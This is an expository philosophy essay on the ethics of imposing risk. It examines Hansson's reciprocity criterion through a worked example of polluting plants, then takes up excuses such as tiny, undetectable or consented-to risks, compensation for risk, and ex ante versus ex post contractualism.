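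But spreading the plants over thirteen towns doesn't make the system equitable. The 26,000 neighbours gain €10 each, while the other 974,000 citizens gain €260 each and bear none of the risk. This looks like a milder version of Hansson's two-class society, in which one class does well and the other barely gains. The plants work to the neighbours' advantage, but they can still complain that they don't get a fair share of the benefits.

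Filters would largely answer that complaint. They would reduce each neighbour's expected harm to €25, and everyone would pay €39 for the thirteen filters. The gap between neighbours and other citizens would shrink from €250 to €25. The filters fail a cost-benefit analysis, because they would reduce the country's total net benefit by about €33 million a year. On Hansson's view, it can be reasonable to accept that loss so that the country's prosperity no longer depends on putting the neighbours at risk.

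In the example, a plant that is impermissible alone can also satisfy the advantage condition once there are twelve more like it, although the number of expected deaths has risen from 0.1 to 1.3 a year. This is awkward because it seems to let a company excuse one wrong by committing twelve others. Hansson could answer that driving works the same way, since a man who reserved the roads for himself would wrong the people he endangered, but general permission to drive gives them something in return. That answer is good but incomplete, because if the managers build the first plant before the others exist, its neighbours bear an uncompensated risk in exchange for a promise they may be unable to enforce.

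A simpler alternative is the *single-owner test* from law and economics, in which we consider what someone would do if she owned both the plant and all the surrounding houses, so that every gain and loss came to her. The test is useful when a company profits only because other people bear its costs. If a factory earned €300,000 a year by causing €500,000 of harm, a single owner would close it.

A single owner who received all the benefits and bore all the harm would reach the same verdicts as the cost-benefit analyst. She would run even one unfiltered plant, and she wouldn't care whether thirteen plants stood beside one town or thirteen. The test gives these results because it treats many people as one. *Risk Ethics* criticises expected utility maximization for making no moral distinction between endangering oneself and endangering somebody else for the same advantage, and the single-owner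 test can't make that distinction either. It would come closer to Hansson's view if we applied it to each neighbour separately and asked whether she would accept all her own risks in return for only her own benefits.

### How large the system may be

Hansson calls his criterion a preliminary proposal that needs further specification. In 2012, Steigleder judged that attempts to determine which risks are acceptable had not got beyond "philosophical sketches". The largest gap in Hansson's proposal is that he doesn't say where one social system ends and another begins.

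The criterion again forbids driving if each act counts as a separate system, and it permits far too much if the whole of society counts as one. In the second case, the manager of a single unfiltered plant could truthfully tell a neighbour that her schools, hospitals and clean water are worth much more to her than €230 a year, though they have nothing to do with the plant. The equity condition gives her some protection, but if society treats her fairly in most other ways, the plant's unfairness may be hard to see in the total.

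Hansson notices a similar problem with expected utility, where grouping decisions differently can change the priority given to protecting workers. His own criterion has the same problem, and he offers no rule for solving it.

One possible limit is to justify a risk only by the benefits that the exposed person would lose if society removed that risk and all others of the same kind. The hospitals would remain if the plant closed, so the manager can't appeal to them.

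This limit gives sensible results for the thirteen plants. If one town closed its own plant and kept the benefits of the other twelve, its residents would each be €240 ahead instead of €10. But they would be asking twelve other towns to bear a risk they had refused themselves. If all thirteen plants closed, each neighbour would lose €260 in benefits and escape €250 of expected harm, so she would be €10 worse off. It is therefore fair to treat the thirteen plants as one system. Filters, however, would remove nine-tenths of the risk at every plant and leave her much better off, so the benefits of having plants can't justify the risk that affordable filters would remove.

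The phrase "of the same kind" is hard to apply. If cars count as their own kind of risk, the man with the wood stove would be better off if society banned them, so his own stove gives him no reason to accept them. If cars and stoves both count as ordinary household pollution, he might have a reason to accept cars in exchange for keeping his stove, because he might lose more by giving it up than he would gain from the absence of cars. Hansson included unlike risks to permit such exchanges. Somebody still has to decide which risks belong together, and people will often favour the grouping that gives the verdict they want.

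### What the advantage is measured against

Whether a system works to someone's advantage depends on what it is compared with. Hansson describes the lower class in his two-class society as slightly better off than people living outside society. This is an extremely low standard, which almost any employer or polluter could meet, since life without medicine, trade or police would be miserable for most people.

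The verdict on thirteen unfiltered plants depends heavily on which comparison we use. Each neighbour is €10 better off than if there were no plants, €186 worse off than if all the plants had filters and €250 worse off than someone who lives far from any plant. Hansson responds to a low baseline by adding the requirement of equity, but he doesn't choose among these comparisons.

The present situation isn't always a fair baseline either. Suppose a company poisons a town's wells and then supplies bottled water in exchange for permission to pollute the air. The townspeople are much better off than they would be with no drinking water, but they should have had clean wells anyway. A fair baseline must therefore leave out harm the company wrongly caused earlier.

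The best comparison is probably with a feasible arrangement that preserves most of the benefits and distributes them more fairly. In the example, this means comparing the plants with plants that have filters, as well as with no plants at all. Someone then has to decide what is feasible. The managers will tend to find improvements too expensive, which is a good reason to give the neighbours some influence over that decision as well.

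We can also judge people's advantage either beforehand or afterwards. *Assessing risky social situations* describes a form of egalitarianism that compares people's expected utilities in advance. If everyone may gain or lose from climate change, depending on which scenario occurs, it may not lower anyone's expected utility. The change then counts as harmless on this view, even though its eventual result would be catastrophic by the same criterion. For example, if floods are certain to ruin half of a country's towns while the other half get better harvests, everyone's prospects could look acceptable as long as nobody knows which towns will flood.

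The thirteen plants have a smaller version of this problem. They will kill about thirteen neighbours in ten years, and those people will not have gained anything comparable to what they lost. Yet if the system had to benefit every person in the end, it could never include a fatal risk, and driving would fail the test again. The advantage condition therefore has to concern people's prospects. An official can still consider separately, as a question of equity, whether the losses will fall on a few people or ruin whole towns at once.

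### Whose values measure the advantage

The figure of €10 also depends on valuing a death at €5 million. A neighbour gains from the thirteen plants only if she values avoiding the risk at less than €260 a year, which corresponds to €5.2 million for a death. Someone who values avoiding the risk 5% more than the assumed average would lose. The plants could therefore benefit the average neighbour while leaving many of the people who live there worse off.

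Hansson's criterion refers to the exposed person's own advantage partly because he wants to treat each person as a sovereign individual with a right to fair treatment. Asking what an average person would accept brings back the fault he found in adding up benefits and harms. Nobody is the average person, and a neighbour with a good reason to object may be too far from the average to affect the result.

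The same exposure is also more dangerous for some people than for others. By the best available estimates, a given dose of radiation carries a cancer risk around 40% higher for women than for men, but recommended exposure limits have used a population average. In the plant case, suppose that all the deaths occur among the 200 neighbours in each town who have asthma. Each of them then has a 1 in 2,000 risk of death each year, an expected harm of €2,500. With thirteen unfiltered plants, each is €2,240 a year worse off, while each of the other 1,800 neighbours is €260 better off. The average neighbour still gains €10, but the managers cannot justify the exposure to a neighbour with asthma by citing that average.

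Using each person's own values has problems too. A poor neighbour might accept the risk for half as much money as the others because she needs the money badly. Seven plants, instead of thirteen, would then be enough to work to her advantage. Companies that could rely on this would have a reason to build their plants beside poor towns. The criterion should not become easier to meet because the people at risk are poor, and the natural way to prevent this is through the equity condition.

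An unusually cautious person causes the opposite problem. If she sincerely regards a one-in-a-billion risk as worse than losing her house, hardly any system will benefit her by her own values. Other people would then have to give up ordinary activities because of her fear. Hansson's view that people accept a practice by using its advantages partly answers this. It applies to someone who drives every day despite worrying about traffic, but not to someone whose fear keeps her off the roads.

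Fischhoff (1994), in *Acceptable Risk*, argues that nobody should decide whether a risk is acceptable without considering the views of everyone who may be exposed to it. He suggests building on the legal idea of a *reasonable person*. A reasonable person need not be an average one, because an objection can be reasonable even if it is rare. The neighbours with asthma are a minority in every town, but anyone in their position would have good reason to object.

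The reasonable-person standard seems to be the best available way to deal with very cautious people, provided officials don't simply assume that reasonable people agree with them. A neighbour's unusual fear would not close the plant, but it could affect how the managers treat her. They could warn her before maintenance work that temporarily increases emissions, or let her see the measurements whenever she likes. A safer system also reduces the disagreement. If all thirteen plants had filters, a neighbour would lose on balance only if she valued a death at more than €44 million, nearly nine times the assumed figure.

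### People who do not take part

In the town with 50,000 drivers, a pedestrian who never drives bears about €500 of expected harm a year and gets nothing from permission to drive. But she probably uses buses, and lorries bring her food. If these vehicles add another €100 of expected harm and are worth €800 to her, she gains €200 from the traffic system as a whole. Hansson's move from like to unlike risks can therefore help with the case of people who don't drive.

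It helps less with a neighbour's pleasure trips. The buses could keep running if the town banned Sunday drives, so the value of the buses doesn't obviously justify those drives to her. She might instead benefit from a wider freedom to impose small risks, which lets her keep a dog or use a wood stove. If she does neither, the town can still improve her position by lowering speed limits and building safe crossings. Equity probably requires this, because she bears the danger of driving without its main benefit.

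Her acceptance is also harder to establish, since she can hardly avoid food that comes by lorry. Hansson's criterion provides no justification for imposing risk on a person who uses none of the advantages. If the criterion is necessary, as in the 2004 wording, such a person can forbid all traffic near her. If it is only sufficient, the drivers need a justification other than reciprocity.

Future people are in a worse position than the pedestrian. Suppose the plant closes after forty years but leaves a pollutant in the soil that causes each later resident €25 of expected harm a year. These residents don't receive the €20 a year from the plant. They can't expose its original managers to a risk in return, and they can't influence a decision made before they were born.

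A defender of reciprocity could argue that each generation inherits roads, medicines and knowledge from the one before and leaves something useful to the next. If the plant's profits paid for a hospital that later residents still used, those residents might gain more than they lost. But this argument has the same boundary problem as the appeal to schools and hospitals, since the earlier generation might have built the hospital without polluting the soil. The inheritance also isn't really an exchange, because later residents can give nothing back.

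It may even be unclear what it means to make a future person better off. Opening or closing a plant can affect who moves to the town, who meets whom and therefore who is born. Some later residents would never have existed without the plant, so we can't compare their lives with the lives they would have had if nobody had built it. Philosophers call this the *non-identity problem*.

Hansson's criterion does not adequately cover future people. Its conditions on acceptance and influence apply only to people who already exist, and the condition on advantage may not apply to a person whose existence depends on the decision. The best substitute is to appoint someone to represent future residents when the authority grants the licence, and to make the company set money aside for cleaning the soil. This would give future residents some protection, but it would rest on a duty towards them rather than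 on a fair exchange.

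## Common excuses: the risk is tiny, undetectable or accepted

Managers who cannot show that the neighbours get a fair exchange may claim that they don't need to. They might say that the risk is too small to matter, that nobody has detected any harm, that the neighbours accepted the danger when they moved in, or that the people who fell ill were themselves to blame. Each of these excuses is sometimes valid, which is why the bad ones are hard to spot.

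### Tiny risks

A *de minimis* risk is one so small that a decision-maker may legitimately ignore it. According to Hansson, the most common proposals for a limit on lethal risks are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000,000, and proposals above 1 in 10,000 are hard to find. He adds that although people do accept lethal risks at these levels, that doesn't make the risks acceptable.

Whether a risk falls within any limit on probability depends on the period the limit covers. With the filter, the plant is well within a yearly limit of 1 in 100,000. Over forty years, however, each neighbour's risk adds up to 1 in 5,000, which is twenty times a lifetime limit of 1 in 100,000.

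Small risks from different sources add up too. Suppose that 2,000 separate activities each expose a woman to a 1 in 1,000,000 risk of death. All of them meet even the stricter limit, but if the risks are independent, her total risk is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}\right)^{2{,}000} \approx 0.002,$$

or about 1 in 500. She would run the same risk by living beside the unfiltered plant for forty years. If she faced all 2,000 risks again every year, she would have about a 1 in 13 chance of dying from one of them within forty years.

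A tiny risk to each person can also be serious when it affects many people at once. Parfit (1981), in *Correspondence*, concedes that it may be irrational to worry about a one-in-a-million chance of causing a single death. But he doubts that it is irrational for a nuclear engineer to worry about an equal chance of killing a million people. The expected number of deaths in the engineer's case is one.

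Reading notes on adambrown.info summarise Parfit's later list of mistakes about small effects. One is to ignore very small chances that affect many people or recur many times. Another is to judge an act only by its own effects and overlook what a group does together. This second mistake seems to be the one made in the case of the 2,000 activities, since each firm can say that stopping would make almost no difference to the woman. However, in *What We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) withdrew the claim that it was a mistake and said that we never need to appeal to the effects of what people do together.

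The objection to the 2,000 firms still holds after this retraction because it applies to each firm separately. If a death counts as €5 million, each firm imposes €5 of expected harm on the woman, whatever the others do. An official who ignores each firm's €5 because it is small ignores €10,000 of expected harm in total.

Still, everyone has to ignore most small risks. Hiller, in *Individual Climate Risks at the Bounds of Rationality*, points out that going for a walk carries a risk of tripping, and staying at home slightly increases the chance of heart disease. He argues that ignoring many small risks is appropriate, given the limits of human rationality. Hansson makes a similar point about engineers, who typically question a few parts of a new product at a time and assume the rest are reliable. But an engineer can return to the other parts, and she has more reason to do so when a failure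 could kill someone.

This is a good reason not to think about every small risk, but a weaker reason to permit people to impose a risk they have already thought about. A man driving to the shops can't calculate the risk he imposes on everyone along the road. But if a company has measured its emissions, put the risk at 1 in 1,000,000, and could remove it with a €10 part, it can hardly claim that the risk was too small to consider.

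Limits play a more modest role in radiation protection. Shrader-Frechette and Persson (2001), in *Ethical Problems in Radiation Protection*, describe three principles that the field's international commission recommended together in 1991. A practice that exposes people to more radiation must bring enough benefit to society. Managers must keep exposures as low as reasonably achievable, taking economic and social factors into account. Each person's dose must also stay below a limit. A dose below the limit can therefore still be wrong if the practice is useless or the managers could easily have reduced the exposure.

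Someone who pleads that a risk is tiny may have chosen a unit that makes it seem so. One chimney's risk to one person in one year, for example, will nearly always look small. An official should ask for each person's total lifetime risk from all similar sources and the number of people exposed. Unless someone keeps track of these figures, nobody knows whether the risk is small enough to ignore.

### Harm that nobody can detect

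Hansson imagines three chemical substances, each of which has reached 1,000 people:

| Substance | Disease | Cases without exposure | Cases with exposure |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| A | Hepatic angiosarcoma, a rare liver cancer | Almost 0 | 5 |
| B | Leukaemia | 10 | 15 |
| C | Lung cancer | 100 | 105 |

Each substance makes five people ill. Doctors can identify the victims of A, because almost nobody else gets the disease. They can't tell which five of the fifteen leukaemia patients would have stayed healthy without B, though Hansson says the increase is clearly distinguishable from chance variation. The effect of C is invisible even in the statistics, because the number of lung cancer cases among 1,000 people often varies by nine or ten by chance.

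Hansson is a little too optimistic about B. If 10 cases are normal, chance will produce 15 or more about 8% of the time, and researchers usually want that figure to be below 5%. Among 10,000 people there would be about 150 cases instead of 100, and chance would almost never produce such a large increase. So whether researchers can detect a harm depends partly on how many people they study.

Larger studies help only up to a point. As a rough rule, Hansson says, epidemiologists can reliably detect only increases of about 10% or more over the normal rate of a disease. One reason is that exposed people may differ from others in other ways, such as how much they smoke, and adding more people to the study doesn't remove those differences. Substance C raises the rate of lung cancer by only 5%, which is below that threshold.

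The lifetime risk of a common fatal disease, such as lung cancer or coronary disease, is around 10%. A substance could increase that risk by a tenth, killing 1 in 100 of the people exposed to it, without even the most sensitive studies showing it. The risks people commonly accept are between a hundred and ten thousand times smaller. Hansson calls this difference the *ethical gap*.

Regulators can use an uncertainty factor to account for risks too small for a study to detect. Suppose a study finds no harm at a certain dose. The true risk at that dose could still be 1 in 100, so a regulator who wants to limit the risk to 1 in 100,000 would permit only a thousandth of the dose. This works only if the risk falls at least in proportion to the dose.

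The plant's effects would fall into this gap. It kills about four of its 2,000 neighbours in forty years. If those deaths were from lung cancer, and lung cancer would have killed 200 of the neighbours anyway, there would be about 204 lung cancer deaths. Chance alone could easily change that total by thirteen. Even a study that counted exactly 200 deaths could not rule out that the plant had caused twenty of them. The managers could truthfully say that no study had found any harm.

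An official could still have good evidence that the plant was killing people, for example from workers elsewhere who had breathed much higher doses. Hansson compares this to pouring a little hot water into a lake. Nobody could measure the temperature change, but we know from basic physics that the lake is warmer.

Hansson (2000), in *Seven Myths of Risk*, says the most dangerous of the seven myths is the belief that scientists will find any serious risk if they look for it. His example is a 1996 statement by the Health Physics Society, an American association of radiation-protection specialists. It recommended giving no numerical risk estimates for doses below 5 rem in one year or 10 rem in a lifetime, because "zero health effects is the most likely outcome". But a risk can be serious even when harm is not the most likely outcome, as in one round of Russian roulette, which a player will most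 likely survive unharmed.

The society's position is more reasonable if it meant that low doses may be completely harmless. Shrader-Frechette and Persson report that it objected to the lack of data at these doses. The international commission nevertheless assumes, as an ethical precaution, that every dose carries a risk proportional to its size. Without data, we cannot tell which side is right. But if regulators wrongly assume there is no risk, the exposed people bear the harm, whereas the opposite mistake costs money and may deprive people of useful technology.

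Hansson thinks it is reasonable to demand less proof before protecting people than before putting a claim in a textbook. Both decisions should use the same evidence and give it the same relative weight, but they can require different amounts of it. He admits this is hard to do consistently, because a toxicologist's results depend on much basic biology that other scientists accepted by the usual standard.

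A related excuse is that effects nobody can perceive can't make an act wrong. Parfit rejected this too, and Shrader-Frechette (1987) argues that probabilistic risk assessment deals with such cases better than Parfit's own framework does. For example, Substance C gives each of the 1,000 people a 1 in 200 chance of lung cancer. The five who fall ill will perceive their illness but won't know what caused it.

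A study that finds no effect may still be good evidence against a large one. If 1,000 people had been in contact with a new substance and none had developed angiosarcoma, the substance would be very unlikely to be as dangerous as A, which would have less than a 1% chance of causing no cases in a group that size. When a company cites such a study, it is useful to ask how large an effect the researchers could have missed. If they could have missed a risk of 1 in 100, the study doesn't show that the risk is below 1 in 100,000.

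### Risks that people have accepted

Consent can make an otherwise outrageous act permissible, as with McCarthy's volunteer for a radiation experiment, but only if the person understands what she is agreeing to. The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* discusses John Stuart Mill's case of a man who is about to cross a bridge without realizing it is unsafe. Choosing to cross doesn't mean he has chosen to risk falling into the river. Similarly, a family did not consent to the plant's emissions by buying a house beside it before anyone had measured them.

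The person must also be capable of deciding. An article from the Prindle Institute notes that the law already refuses to recognize some consent given by mentally incapacitated people, and that courts can void contracts signed under severe intoxication. She must be able to refuse without excessive hardship. The risk must also remain the one she agreed to, and many rollup users cannot count on that.

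Employers often argue that workers accept the risks of a job by taking it. Suppose a job pays a woman €5,000 a year more than her next best offer and exposes her to €3,000 of expected harm, including €300 from an unguarded saw. She takes it because she comes out €2,000 ahead. A guard for the saw would cost €50 a year. Her choice shows that she prefers the whole job to her alternatives, but it doesn't show that she prefers it without the guard, because nobody offered her the job with one. Likewise, buying a useful product doesn't show that the buyer prefers it with a defect that the manufacturer could have fixed cheaply.

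Workers in the radiation industry have often had less protection than the public, partly on the assumption that they have consented to the risk. Shrader-Frechette and Persson urge more caution about this double standard. A worker's consent can justify more risk when she has better alternatives and is better informed, but it never justifies exposing her to a danger that her employer could have removed for €50.

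One person's consent also can't justify exposing somebody else. The European Union's 1996 radiation standards reflected this in their treatment of pregnant workers, who had accepted a radiation worker's risks only for themselves. Once a woman had told her employer that she was pregnant, the employer had to give the unborn child protection comparable to that of a member of the public.

*The Case against a Smoker's License* defends smoke-free workplace laws in the same way. These laws protect non-smokers, workers and children from other people's smoke, so they are compatible with Mill's view that the state may use force only to prevent harm to others. Even if every customer in a pub accepts the smoke, the landlord still has to justify it to the barman, and can't do so by citing the customers' consent. The barman's refusal need not give him a veto over every risk.

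One way to test a claim that someone consented to a risk is to ask what would have happened if she had said no. If the plant's emissions would have reached her anyway, the managers didn't rely on her consent and can't appeal to it now. A company's claim that people have accepted a risk is also suspect if the company resists attempts to tell them about it.

### Harm that people help to bring on themselves

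Sometimes the exposed person contributes to the harm, as smokers do. Tobacco companies often defend themselves by appealing to the smoker's right to smoke. Hansson calls this *extended antipaternalism* because it extends an argument against interfering with people who risk their own health into a defence of those who help them do so.

Hansson argues that Mill's principle protects smokers, who harm themselves, but doesn't extend to the company that markets the cigarettes. The company contributes to harming someone else, which the principle allows the state to prevent. The state can therefore leave smokers alone and still restrict cigarette marketing. Hansson applies the same reasoning to a driver who carries passengers without seat belts. Even if the passengers have a right to risk their own lives this way, it doesn't follow that the driver has a right to put them at risk.

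The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg gave consent more weight. As *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* explains, he held that a harm or risk to which someone voluntarily consents is never a good reason for a criminal prohibition. This applies whether the person injures himself or lets somebody else endanger him. A defender of Feinberg could add that a right to smoke is of little use if nobody may sell tobacco.

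That is a fair objection to a complete ban, which would greatly restrict smokers as well as companies. But Hansson claims only that opponents of paternalism need not reject such restrictions. They can give weight to a smoker's interest in buying cigarettes without granting the seller a right to profit from the smoker's illness. And Feinberg's principle protects a seller only when the customer's consent is voluntary, which addiction makes doubtful for many smokers.

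*The Limits of Corporate Social Responsibility* describes how British American Tobacco used the argument when it asked regulators to respect adults' right to make informed choices and the industry's ability to compete. The study classifies this as one of the company's techniques of neutralization, which are ways of making questionable conduct seem justified.

When a customer's freedom and a company's profits conflict, it is easier to see which one the company is defending. According to *Looking back and planning ahead*, Japan Tobacco International argued in New Zealand that a dramatic reduction in the nicotine content of cigarettes amounted to prohibition. Smokers could still have smoked, and they would have found it easier to stop. A company mainly concerned with their freedom would have had less reason to object, although it could fairly have said that some adults want the nicotine.

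The excuse also works only if the victim's responsibility reduces everyone else's. If a speeding driver crashes and kills a passenger who refused to wear a seat belt, the passenger's refusal contributed to his death, but the driver is no less responsible for speeding.

*Right to recommend, wrong to require* reports a controversial view that patients who are to blame for their own illness, such as smokers with lung cancer, should have lower priority for treatment. Even if that were right, it would not reduce what smokers can demand from somebody who made them ill, because it concerns what they can demand from a health service, which didn't.

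Suppose the plant's emissions are especially dangerous to smokers. The 400 smokers among its neighbours each bear a yearly risk of 1 in 5,000, and the 1,600 non-smokers each bear 1 in 80,000. The plant still causes 0.1 expected deaths a year, of which 0.08 are among the smokers. If the managers could disregard people who had contributed to their own illness, they would leave out four-fifths of the expected deaths.

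The managers are right that they aren't responsible for the cancers that smoking would have caused anyway. But the 0.08 deaths are in addition to those, and the smokers did not choose to breathe the plant's emissions when they chose to smoke. Each smoker bears €1,000 of expected harm from the plant a year for a benefit of €20, so the managers owe smokers a stronger justification than they owe the other neighbours.

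## Other tests: compensation, sufficient reasons and principles acceptable to each person

A company that has no valid excuse and gives its neighbours no fair exchange can still offer them money. The plant's managers could pay each of the 2,000 neighbours €250 a year, the full value of the risk, which comes to €500,000 a year. If all the citizens shared the cost, each would pay 50 cents, and everyone, including the neighbours, would be €19.50 a year better off than without the plant. Some philosophers think such compensation is central to the ethics of risk. Others ask whether there are good enough reasons for the risk, or whether each person could accept the principle that permits it.

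### Paying for the risk itself

McCarthy argues that people who impose a risk owe compensation for the risk itself, even if nobody is harmed. He starts from the case of the borrowed medicine, in which I owe you compensation even though I was right to take it. He holds that we should judge a risk morally by its expected harm. On this view, exposing a woman to a 1 in 20,000 chance of losing €5 million is morally equivalent to taking €250 from her, so if taking the money creates a debt, imposing the risk does too.

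McCarthy describes two ways to compensate people for risk. Under the *Direct Payment Rule*, the person who imposes the risk pays everyone exposed to it. Under the *Natural Lottery Rule*, that person fully compensates anyone who suffers the harm and pays nobody else. McCarthy argues that a reliable promise of full compensation is worth as much beforehand as a direct payment, because it leaves the exposed person no worse off whether or not the harm occurs.

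Direct payment for risk would be impractical in traffic. Suppose that driving past someone gives her a one in ten million risk of death. If a death is valued at €5 million, the driver owes her 50 cents, and if he passes 200 people on his way to work, he owes €100 in total. The paralysis problem would return as endless small debts. Under the Natural Lottery Rule, he owes nothing unless he hits somebody, and nobody needs to find out who was on the pavement or how likely an accident was. McCarthy thinks these practical advantages are so large that the Natural Lottery Rule should govern most risks.

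This would also give negligence law a moral basis. Suppose two drivers look at their phones at the same moment, and only one hits a cyclist. The law makes only the driver who hit the cyclist pay, although the other was just as careless, so that driver seems to pay for bad luck. On McCarthy's view, both drivers took on the same liability when they looked away, and the collision determines which one has to pay. McCarthy defends punishing successful crimes more severely than failed attempts in a similar way.

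The right McCarthy proposes doesn't fit negligence law perfectly. Under that law, a driver usually owes nothing if he took proper care and his brakes failed without warning. McCarthy's proposed right covers every risk, so it seems to require the careful driver to pay compensation too. A defender could reply that there are practical reasons for the law not to enforce every moral duty to compensate.

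McCarthy argues that a victim cannot claim twice, once for the risk and once for the injury. On this view the victim has only one right, because knowingly harming someone is imposing a risk on her with a probability of one.

The Natural Lottery Rule has a more serious problem with death. Full compensation would leave the victim no worse off than if nobody had endangered her, and no payment can do that for someone who has died. Money for her children isn't full compensation, though it may matter a great deal to her while she is alive. For fatal risks, McCarthy's argument therefore seems to leave only direct payment, so the driver would again owe €100.

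A better reply is that drivers owe one another roughly equal amounts, so their debts cancel. This reply borrows from Hansson's idea of reciprocal benefit, and it works only for people who impose similar risks on each other. The neighbours don't endanger the managers, so nothing cancels the €250 debt.

### Sufficient reasons

Steigleder holds that people have a right not to be exposed to risk without sufficient reasons, but also a limited right to endanger others. He therefore distinguishes two types of risk. A general prohibition on *F-risks* (risks to freedom) would restrict people's freedom too much. Anyone who imposes a *W-risk* (a risk to well-being) needs a sufficient reason, because a general permission would leave people too poorly protected.

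Ordinary driving looks like an F-risk, and the unfiltered plant looks like a W-risk. If every company were allowed to expose its neighbours to a 1 in 20,000 yearly risk of death, someone who lived near ten plants would have about a 1 in 50 chance of dying from their emissions within forty years. A ban on unfiltered plants would cost each citizen only the €3 for a filter.

An obvious objection is that the principles are empty, because they don't specify which reasons are sufficient or how far the right to endanger others extends. That right may also be redundant, since freedom presumably already counts as a sufficient reason for imposing a risk. Steigleder replies that the principles belong to a general theory of rights, which can fill the gaps. He also thinks that stating the right to endanger others separately draws attention to something easy to miss in the right against exposure.

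In his theory, a right carries more weight the more a person needs what it protects in order to lead a self-determined life. This would explain why I may take your spare medicine to save my life. But nobody may sacrifice one person for others, however many would benefit.

This helps with the filter, since a neighbour's life matters more than anyone's €3. But the choice is between a certain loss of €3 and a small chance of death, and ranking life above property doesn't settle how small that chance must be before the money may take priority. Steigleder doesn't think a theory of risk can give precise answers to every question. That is reasonable, but the official must still decide the hardest part of the case herself.

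### Principles that each person could accept

T. M. Scanlon's *contractualism* holds that an act is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject forbid it. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, explains two conditions on reasonable rejection. First, people may object only on their own behalf, so a million small complaints never add up to a large one. Second, you cannot reasonably reject a principle because it burdens you if every alternative would burden somebody else much more. For instance, nobody may kill Bob to spare ten million people slight discomfort, because none of them has a complaint nearly as serious as his.

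Contractualists disagree about how to apply this to risk. Johann Frick, Aaron James and Rahul Kumar defend *ex ante contractualism*, judging a practice by each person's prospects beforehand. James uses it to explain why ambulances may break traffic rules. The exemption puts everyone in slightly more danger, but it improves each person's prospects because any of us may one day need to reach a hospital quickly. Defenders of *ex post contractualism* judge a practice by the harm somebody can be expected to end up suffering, even if nobody yet knows who.

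The hardest cases are those in which one group gains and another only bears risk. Endörfer discusses Kumar's example of Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies but lives under a flight path. Ten million people are in his position, and each has a one in a million chance of being hit by aeroplane debris over a lifetime, so on average ten of them will be hit. Jeb is hit and loses an arm.

Ex ante contractualists permit air travel because a one-in-a-million risk is a smaller burden than giving up flying. Ex post contractualists forbid it, at least without compensation, because losing an arm is worse than anything the passengers would suffer by not flying.

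The ex ante test permits the planes but forbids the unfiltered plant, unless the neighbours receive payment. A neighbour can complain that the plant leaves her €230 a year worse off, while a citizen elsewhere would lose only €20 if it closed. Because the test compares one person with another, her complaint would still be the stronger one if a billion people each gained €20 from the plant.

Discounting complaints by their probability can also give bad results. Fried, in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, discusses Sophia Reibetanz's example of a hundred labourers in a field with an unexploded mine. One of them is certain to suffer a serious injury unless a bystander disarms it, which will give him pneumonia. The injury is ten times as bad as pneumonia, but each labourer has only a 1 in 100 chance of suffering it, so each has a complaint only a tenth as strong as the bystander's:

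$$\frac{1}{100} \times 10 = 0.1.$$

The bystander may therefore leave the mine where it is. If somebody identified the labourer who was going to step on it, the bystander would have to disarm it, even though no more people would be in danger. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, similarly objects that the ex ante view gives moral significance to irrelevant information about who people are. Rüger argues that Frick fails to justify giving identified lives priority over unidentified ones. In the plant case, the managers would have a reason not to develop a blood test that could show which neighbours the emissions will kill.

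### Does contractualism collapse into adding up?

Contractualists try to avoid adding up benefits and harms across people, but Fried argues that they mostly fail. When everyone has the same prospects, the principle that is best for each person also has the largest total net benefit, which is why Harsanyi's participants agreed with the cost-benefit analyst about the plant.

Judging practices afterwards avoids this result, but Fried thinks it leads back to gridlock, because almost every useful activity has some victim who could have vetoed it. Fried also doubts that contractualists can avoid this problem by treating certain harms differently from risks. If a vaccine kills one in a million people and ten million receive it, we can say that each person runs a tiny risk or that about ten people will die. Both describe the same vaccinations, so the verdict shouldn't depend on which description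 we use.

A contractualist can answer that the plant's risks are unequal, and that contractualism protects people when risks are unequal. Fried accepts that it can then reach different conclusions from adding up everyone's gains and losses, but she considers these cases unusual and predicts that contractualists will give way when protecting a minority becomes expensive. Scanlon himself permits air travel because he thinks a ban would be "too confining". Fried may be right that the risks of most accidents are roughly equal beforehand. But she also points out that land-use disputes often involve danger concentrated in one place, so an official deciding where to put a plant will regularly face the cases she considers unusual. Protecting the plant's neighbours also wouldn't be very expensive.

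Public health provides another test of ex ante contractualism. Suppose a health service can remove only one of two dangers. One gives each of a hundred people a 1 in 10 chance of death, and the other gives each of a million people a 1 in 50,000 chance. Anyone who adds up expected deaths will help the million, because that prevents twenty deaths instead of ten. An ex ante contractualist will help the hundred, because each of them has a much stronger complaint. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, argues that the view fits our intuitions in many such cases. He doubts that it can accommodate all of them, but thinks that any ethics of risk should take account of the considerations it identifies.

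Compensation also brings back the adding up of benefits and harms across people. If every risk has a price and money is easy to transfer, any project whose total benefits exceed its total harms produces enough to pay everyone who would lose by it. With those payments, the projects acceptable to each person are exactly the ones that pass a cost-benefit analysis. The neighbours get a better deal, which is important, but compensation doesn't change which plants go ahead.

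### Paying beforehand or afterwards

Kumar thinks people in Jeb's position couldn't reasonably reject air travel if airlines took proper care and compensated anyone who was hit. Endörfer argues that ex ante contractualists have no good reason to insist on compensation after an accident. Suppose $500,000 would fully compensate Jeb for his injury. The airlines could promise that sum to each victim, or give 50 cents to each of the ten million people under the flight paths. Both schemes cost about $5 million, and before any accident both are worth 50 cents to a risk-neutral person. That person would therefore prefer a dollar in advance to the promise of compensation. But it would be callous to tell Jeb after the accident that he had already been paid.

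Some replies to this objection are weak. People might fear being left without compensation, but the airlines could add a few cents to make up for that fear. The airlines could also pay both the 50 cents and the $500,000, but this package is worth a dollar beforehand, so a direct payment of slightly more than a dollar would be worth more.

An ex ante contractualist might say that we owe Jeb help simply because he is badly hurt. Endörfer replies that if this duty is limited to something like a ride to hospital, the ex ante view is still callous. If the duty is generous enough to make up for the lost arm, the ex post contractualist can also use it to permit air travel, so the ex ante view loses its main advantage.

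A better reply is that most people dislike risk and would want insurance against losing an arm. Endörfer thinks a large enough direct payment, such as $10,000, would still persuade them. Paying that to ten million people would cost $100 billion, 20,000 times the expected cost of compensating the victims. He responds that contractualists can't add up the costs to the people who pay, but even if a hundred million passengers shared the bill, each would have to pay $1,000. His objection doesn't depend on the larger figure, though, because a few dollars might satisfy many people. It seems sound, because a practice that will predictably cause people to lose their arms should include a way to look after them.

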